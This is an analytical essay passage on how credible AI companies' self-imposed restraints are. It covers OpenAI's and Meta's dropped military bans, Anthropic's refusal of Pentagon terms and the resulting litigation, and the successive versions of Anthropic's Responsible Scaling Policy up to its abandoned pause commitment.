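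Meta changed its position more openly than OpenAI did. Its acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, barred military and warfare uses. In November 2024 Meta kept the written ban but announced an exception for US defense and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The ban had never been strong evidence of sincerity, because Meta gave Llama away and so lost no sales by refusing military users. Meta also had little means of stopping a military that had downloaded the model. Shortly before the announcement, news outlets reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version.

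### A ban that had cost little

OpenAI's ban was also weak evidence while it was in force, because the company had few military sales to lose in 2023. In November of that year, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said most AI products like OpenAI's "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles.

It isn't clear that OpenAI enforced the ban either. In the spring of 2023, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps for the military, publicly discussed using something like ChatGPT. When The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would apply its policy, a spokesperson replied with a link to the policy (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023). The Pentagon was meanwhile experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sold them to the government under its own terms, according to a Wired report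 that Gizmodo summarized. OpenAI gave up even less business by leaving its main reseller out of the ban.

Observers should have raised their trust in OpenAI very little because of the ban, since an insincere company would have been happy to publish one like it. Observers who responded that way have little to correct now. Those who took the ban as proof of principle have more, but they made much of their mistake in 2023. OpenAI gave up the full ban before it had any large Pentagon contract, so its leaders can't have valued the ban much more than the business they hoped to win.

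OpenAI didn't announce the change, which is a separate reason for doubt. It had a respectable reason in the DARPA work but gave it only after a journalist had found the deletion. A company that expected its reason to persuade people would have had little to lose by publishing it with the new policy. Silence makes more sense for a company hoping to avoid criticism, so it should lower trust somewhat more than an announced change would have. The silence isn't damning in itself, because companies often revise such pages and seldom announce it, and this rewrite changed much else.

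It should also lower trust in the other restraints on the page, since OpenAI might drop those just as quietly. OpenAI handled its latest revision better. On October 21, 2026, a month before the new rules took effect, it noted in the changelog that they included approval requirements for national security uses. The January 2024 entry still refers only to clarity and guidance.

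## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of Claude or lose its government business, and Anthropic refused. Google and OpenAI had ended broader bans under much milder pressure, but Anthropic's two limits were all that remained of a longer list.

### What Anthropic had already given up

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed lawful analysis of foreign intelligence but kept the bans on censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. That November Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was to run for two years and was worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as its rivals' agreements.

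By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were even looser. They permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction, and Anthropic agreed to remove most of them.

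So Anthropic had also reversed itself, by narrowing its restraints. Much of this happened in contracts, where outsiders had little chance of noticing it.

### The two limits

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that Anthropic still refused, "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets with no human involved. He gave different reasons for the two refusals.

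He objected to domestic surveillance on principle. In his view, agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data and analyze it with AI only because the law hasn't caught up. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable. He said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

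If Anthropic allows Claude to control weapons once Claude is reliable enough, and with the oversight Amodei also asked for, that decision will be consistent with the reason the company gave in 2026. Anthropic gave no similar condition for lifting its limit on surveillance.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful uses to allow. Thayer (2026) made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty in military operations.

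Two incidents made this worry more concrete. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to resent that. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's role. Palantir took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic denied raising concerns beyond routine technical matters, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

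### The deadline

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or else he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei noted that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

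Amodei refused on February 26, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designations. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude.

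The negotiations hadn't quite ended with the designation. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the recent talks were about ways to serve the Pentagon within the two limits, or to leave smoothly. He also offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

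### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Designation under a procurement law on sabotage | Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First order | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
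| Ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism, and Anthropic was no saboteur | The law covers anyone who might restrict a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Position at the end of November | No longer in force, but open to appeal | In force; Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case |

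In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining complaint was that Anthropic's public criticism made the company untrustworthy. Lin also ruled against the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

The majority in Washington relied on the fact that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", which they considered legally irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

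On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain at the start of December.

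### What the refusal cost

The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Particle News put at roughly $14 billion in February. If that had been all Anthropic stood to lose, an insincere company might well have refused too, for the publicity.

Hegseth had threatened much more than the contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's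 order, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia, a military supplier, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

Anthropic estimated its losses in the billions while seeking a court's protection, so it had every reason to make them look large. The March injunction also prevented much of the damage. But in October, Anthropic still warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

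Anthropic gained from the refusal as well. On February 28 Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to LightSource. Employees of OpenAI and Google, groups of former judges, and groups of retired military officers filed briefs supporting the company in court, and such admiration helps with hiring. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion within months, but most of that growth can't be due to the refusal, because businesses were rapidly adopting its coding tools and people who download a free app bring in little money.

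The government also kept some contact with Anthropic. Judge Lin noted that by April, Anthropic was discussing its Mythos model with the White House and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

Anthropic had to decide on February 26 without knowing any of this. It could hope that Hegseth was bluffing or that judges would stop him, but it couldn't count on either, and only one of the two courts did stop him. A modest chance of losing several billion dollars amounts to an expected loss greater than the value of the whole Pentagon agreement, so the expected cost of refusing was probably large, though well below the company's worst-case figures.

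### Refusing now and promising to refuse later

Until the Pentagon objected, Anthropic had given up almost nothing by keeping the two limits. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that they had not affected "a single government mission". An insincere company could have put the same limits in its contracts in 2024, taken credit for them, and planned to drop them if a customer complained.

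That plan no longer works once the customer has complained and set a deadline. The company must then either give up the restraint or accept the penalty, so observers can see what it does under pressure.

Some invented figures illustrate how much difference this makes. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would write such limits into a contract, seeing the limits raises the probability that a company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If 60% of the sincere companies and 15% of the insincere ones would then refuse an ultimatum like Hegseth's, a refusal raises it to 82%. But if 40% of the insincere companies would refuse, because they expected new customers or an easy win in court, a refusal raises it only to 63%.

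A skeptic can argue for the higher percentage because giving in would also have hurt Anthropic. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and many of the company's employees had joined because of its stance on safety. Backing down a month later would have embarrassed him and might have led to resignations. Fearon calls this kind of commitment tying one's hands. But Amodei wrote the essay after the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop the limits, when a leader who expected to give in would have had good reason to keep quiet.

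The terms OpenAI accepted are a better argument for the lower percentage. A US official said they were the compromise Anthropic had rejected. If so, Anthropic could have kept the business and most of its reputation by accepting them, and a company that cared only about looking principled would have been strongly tempted to do so.

### Were the limits too narrow to matter?

PPC Land reports that Amodei told CBS News Anthropic objected to only two of the uses the military wanted and accepted about 98 to 99 percent of them. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans, and the limit on weapons allows any system that keeps a human involved. An expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, criticized Anthropic's military engagements.

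These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic is cautious about war in general, which Amodei never claimed, but weaker reasons to doubt that it meant the two limits. The limits were important enough that the Pentagon was willing to punish a supplier over them, and a company that wanted to avoid the dispute could have given up the last 1 or 2 percent as it had given up the rest.

The limits are also hard to enforce, because Anthropic has no technical means of stopping a prohibited use in the Pentagon's systems and can't see what the military asks Claude to do. If the Pentagon had agreed to the limits and then ignored them, Anthropic might never have found out. Its refusal is therefore evidence of what it was willing to agree to, but much weaker evidence that the limits would have prevented anything.

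### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, two days after Amodei's refusal. The Pentagon could still use Claude during the phase-out. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

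Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that the use had not broken Anthropic's red lines because a human makes the final decision. The two statements are consistent, because if a person approved every strike, no weapon was fully autonomous, whatever Claude contributed. But Amodei had to rely on the Pentagon's assurance that a person did approve every strike.

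A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so this pace doesn't prove that anyone approved a target without checking it. It does show how little Anthropic's limit on weapons requires. A human must decide, but the rule doesn't specify how long they should take, what they should check, or how far they may rely on a model's suggestion. Amodei had argued that current AI was too unreliable to choose targets alone. That unreliability is also dangerous when a hurried officer accepts the software's recommendation, and Anthropic had no limit on that.

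Anthropic had never claimed to rule out helping with targeting, so Minab doesn't make its refusal less sincere. But people who admired the refusal as a stand against AI in warfare credited the company with a restraint it didn't have.

### A refusal and a reversal in the same weeks

In the same weeks, Anthropic ended its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. This is hard to assess for observers who judge each company as a whole, because the same leaders kept one restraint at great risk and gave up another.

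There is no contradiction if each restraint is judged separately. A company can care more about staying out of domestic surveillance than about the business it would lose, and care less about a pause than about keeping up with its competitors. The two restraints also differ in how much they depend on other companies. Anthropic's refusal, like Google's weapons ban, kept the company itself from taking part, though it couldn't keep AI out of the Pentagon. A pause is meant to reduce a danger to everyone, and it may do little if only one company pauses.

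This distinction could be right even though it is convenient for Anthropic. The company probably didn't plan the refusal to distract from the broken promise, because Hegseth chose the deadline.

Leaders who accept a large risk for one principle are somewhat more likely to do so for another, particularly if the sacrifice is similar. Before refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic had, by Amodei's account, given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. It lost customers both times, but neither decision required it to develop its models more slowly. The two decisions are therefore good evidence that Anthropic will turn away business for its principles, but much weaker evidence that it would let a competitor get ahead.

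## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made this promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a company's models to the safeguards they require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that no AI company had published such a framework before and that eleven others have done so since. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had reached a threshold very similar to one that could have required it to stop under the old policy.

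### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet do much harm with them. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

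Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, which for ASL-3 were mainly security against theft of the model, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, such as software that detects dangerous requests, had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

All this depended on Anthropic noticing in time that a model was getting close to the next level, so the policy set out a procedure:

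1. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power behind it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months in any case.
2. It would design the tests to go off early, when the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the real danger.
3. If a test went off and the next level's containment measures were ready, training could continue.
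4. If they weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write a better one and update the policy before going on. If it hadn't, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
5. If a model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock it down at once, and its leaders would decide whether to delete it.

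The promise, in bold type on the second page, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It sounded as though Anthropic seriously expected to pause, although outsiders couldn't check whether it was setting money aside.

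Two less prominent passages became important later. Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to the policy to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote the policy but kept the core of the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version used the term "capability threshold" for the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

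Anthropic removed much of the detailed procedure. It dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure, and doubled the interval between tests to six months. In place of fixed tests, it would have to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic also admitted to some small lapses under the first version that few companies would have published, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and, in one area, never designing its tests around the buffer.

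Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. Version 2.2, on May 14, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a foreign state. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic had thus relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it. Its explanation was reasonable. It feared that many amateurs would get help with weapons, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft by one of a few skilled employees. But a company that finds a requirement too hard can usually find a reasonable explanation for changing it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts such changes against the whole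 experiment, writing that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

By this point the steps for pausing covered only ASL-3. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw or delete the model. Meanwhile it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. For ASL-4, which Anthropic still had not defined, the policy made only the general commitment in its opening lines.

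### From an emergency exception to a competitor clause

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, but the first one was narrow. Version 1.0 of the policy let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". The example it gave was a situation in which a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

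A week later, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and had helped develop the idea of such policies, proposed a broader escape clause. It worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. METR suggested that developers could leave themselves room to continue in that situation, but should tell their employees, board and government that they were using the clause. They should also admit that their own development was no longer safe.

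The second version of the RSP had a similar provision in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

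An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exit, and the danger had to be serious but no longer imminent. The justification had also changed. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its rules in an emergency to help prevent a disaster, whereas the competitor clause let it do so because its own addition to the danger would be small. That is very close to the excuse Anthropic had ruled out in its 2023 footnote.

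Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They are right, and anyone who read the footnote after October 2024 could have known this. But Anthropic never invoked the clause. It gave up the promise in February 2026, before the exception applied, writing that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

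### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model, moved into the second group, along with the general promise to pause. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

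Anthropic also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would reach once it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but that ruling out that the model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had little to gain from the change. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, a subject on which it was already publishing reports.

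Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and now promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

To make up for what it removed, Anthropic added several things:

- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. They cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant extra risks.
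- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. It describes these as "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch research projects on unusually strong security. Launching a project is, of course, much easier than finishing it.
- Outside review of a Risk Report, required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted a lot of it.
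- Commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and it can't match them.

Williams and Freund explain how Anthropic reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if other companies didn't follow. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs, or if it is far enough ahead.

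Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy didn't require it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, demand external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace scarce experts rather than just significantly help a team, but the weapons no longer have to be far worse than COVID-19. Version 3.4 narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

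| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What would let it carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | An extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | If it couldn't make a dangerous model acceptably safe | A rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | With a highly capable model, if it clearly led or if all such rivals were safer | Any other situation |
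| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0, with a statement that it might also pause in other cases | Any other situation |

### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, developed the original idea with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. By his account, the first goal was partly achieved. Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks about biological weapons required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without the RSP.

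In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. The original plan had assumed that crossing a threshold would give Anthropic clear evidence to show governments and other companies. Without that evidence, a pause would be hard to explain.

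This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade others, but a weaker reason to drop the safeguards. Anthropic already had a rule for ambiguous cases. Version 2.2 required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic applied this rule to biological weapons risk in May 2025, and it says the cost was reasonable.

Karnofsky's complaint about incentives is more troubling. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to adopt extremely expensive safeguards or stop, so the people assessing its models were under pressure to find that the models hadn't reached one. He thinks Anthropic can describe its risks more honestly when the consequences of doing so are less severe. He may well be right about the pressure, but any rule that a company enforces on itself could create similar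 pressure, and another remedy would have been to let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

The safeguards were also difficult to put in place. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years or a security effort that would slow the company just as much. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

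That quotation makes the old policy look harder to follow than it was. Williams and Freund point out that the ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, one level below the one in the quotation. Version 2.2 of the policy set ASL-4 as the minimum for the highest research threshold, though Anthropic expected that it might need a stronger standard. SL4 would still have been very hard to reach. But if Anthropic could have reached it by making large sacrifices, it chose to forgo a safeguard it could have had.

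Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time its models became this capable. Instead, policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Critics answer that Anthropic could have done more to change this. Mowshowitz complains that its leaders have seldom said publicly how bad they think the situation is. Williams and Freund argue that if the core problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

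### Does it help to pause alone?

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each run an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 27%. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 19%. The pause would leave the world worse off only if the risk from each of the other two rose above about 14.6%. That could happen if they hired the paused company's researchers, or if nobody was left at the frontier to show that stronger safeguards were practical. Anthropic has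 good reason to worry about this, but it has to show that the effect would be large.

The argument is stronger if the risks overlap. A terrorist who can get the same help from any of three models loses nothing if one of them disappears. Kaplan seems to have had this in mind when he spoke of a scenario in which Anthropic was not "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Theft is similar, since a state that can't steal Claude may steal a competitor's model. Accidents are different, because if Anthropic lost control of one of its own models, it would hardly matter that OpenAI might have lost control of one too. So competition is a fairly good reason to relax safeguards against misuse and theft when others don't have them, but a poor reason to relax safeguards against accidents.

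A pause might also change what others do. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Karnofsky expects that in the current climate Anthropic would instead look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that in a race, an offer to call a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader. Nobody has tested either prediction, since OpenAI's halt in August 2026 lasted only two weeks for most of the work it affected.

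### Was it a promise?

After the change, some people at Anthropic said that outsiders had read too much into the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed strongly. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. When Habryka questioned them about the earlier, disputed undertaking not to advance the frontier, they told him that the RSP, unlike that one, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

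In 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to a critic's online complaint that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. He wrote that the conditions "are very clear", quoted the sentence in bold, and said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". He also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause.

In 2026 Hubinger defended his 2023 comment. He explained that he had said the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He also pointed out that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, and agreed that people should now have less faith in that plan. Read literally, his comment is consistent with Anthropic moving the lines. But the critic wanted to know whether the company would stop, and a reader told so firmly that it had committed itself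 would be unlikely to guess that it could remove the commitment before it applied.

Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the first version and many employees' remarks in 2023 and 2024 gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgment that deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly. He still thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context and that version 3.0 was a better policy. Karnofsky wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Even Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself has been consistent about this.

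Anthropic's own documents support the critics. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said that it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and that the commitment to pause was perhaps its most notable feature. In the policy itself, it described its most immediate commitments as "difficult, binding constraints". (An economist might call any limit binding if it affects what a company does, so this phrase proves less than it seems to.)

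The RSP always included a procedure for changing it, which required board approval and consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic followed that procedure. But a procedure for improving a promise gives little warning that the promise may be dropped, especially when the company says it expects only incremental changes. The 2023 RSP was much closer to a promise than Google's list of banned uses was, though the competitor clause had weakened it by late 2024.

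### Who relied on it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were still considering stricter ones. He thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that Anthropic had also used them to attract investors who cared about safety.

In reply, Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He expected that some employees had used the RSP to dismiss critics. He disagreed about regulation, saying the early commitments were meant to make laws more likely by showing that they could work. He declined to discuss fundraising, but pointed out that Anthropic's first big investment round came well before the RSP.

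The evidence on recruitment is fairly good because it includes an admission from inside the company. The rest of the evidence is thinner. Several critics say that people made career decisions because of the promise, but Karnofsky was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. It is even harder to know what governments would have done without the promise. Anthropic says its policy inspired similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months and informed later laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, the promise gave Anthropic influence over its own regulation. Those laws mainly require companies to publish a framework and follow it, which is much less than requiring them to pause.

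Most of these are early benefits, which Anthropic kept after the reversal. But Anthropic did bear the burdens that came due. It built the ASL-3 safeguards, and when it set the standard, it expected security to need roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. It never had to pause, because none of its models reached the point where the policy clearly required it.

According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February. In May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still called the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The change had been discussed but not decided, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. Still, for about a year, someone considering a job at Anthropic would have read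 about a firm commitment that the employees interviewing them knew to be in doubt.

### A justified change with a price

Many of Anthropic's critics don't think it should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. He would like the company to stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks the RSP would be an odd reason to do so.

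Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He thinks Anthropic was right to say openly that it wouldn't keep its promise, and that this was more honest than waiting until it broke the promise. But a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't undo the harm to people who relied on it, or remove their reasons to trust the next one less. He therefore wants Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" and say it "intends" to do things. He has also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

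Both writers can hold these views without contradiction, since Anthropic may have been right to drop the promise in 2026 and wrong to make it so firmly in 2023. Defenders of version 3.0 mostly argue about the decision to drop the promise, and critics mostly about the decision to make it so firmly.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they felt less had been lost than others did. They compared three options: Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the competitor clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much it added to the danger, so they preferred the third option. They valued the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models the public can't use.

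Their comparison is a little generous to Anthropic. The temptation they see in the competitor clause remains under version 3.0, because Anthropic may still justify going ahead by comparing its risks with other developers'. If this risk comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also could have kept the promise until the clause applied. Karnofsky considered this and didn't think it would have been obviously wrong, but he believed the old requirements were already distorting the company's plans.

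Williams and Freund have reservations because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses most of what to redact. They think it could also have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's safety goals. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

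### The threshold of November 2026

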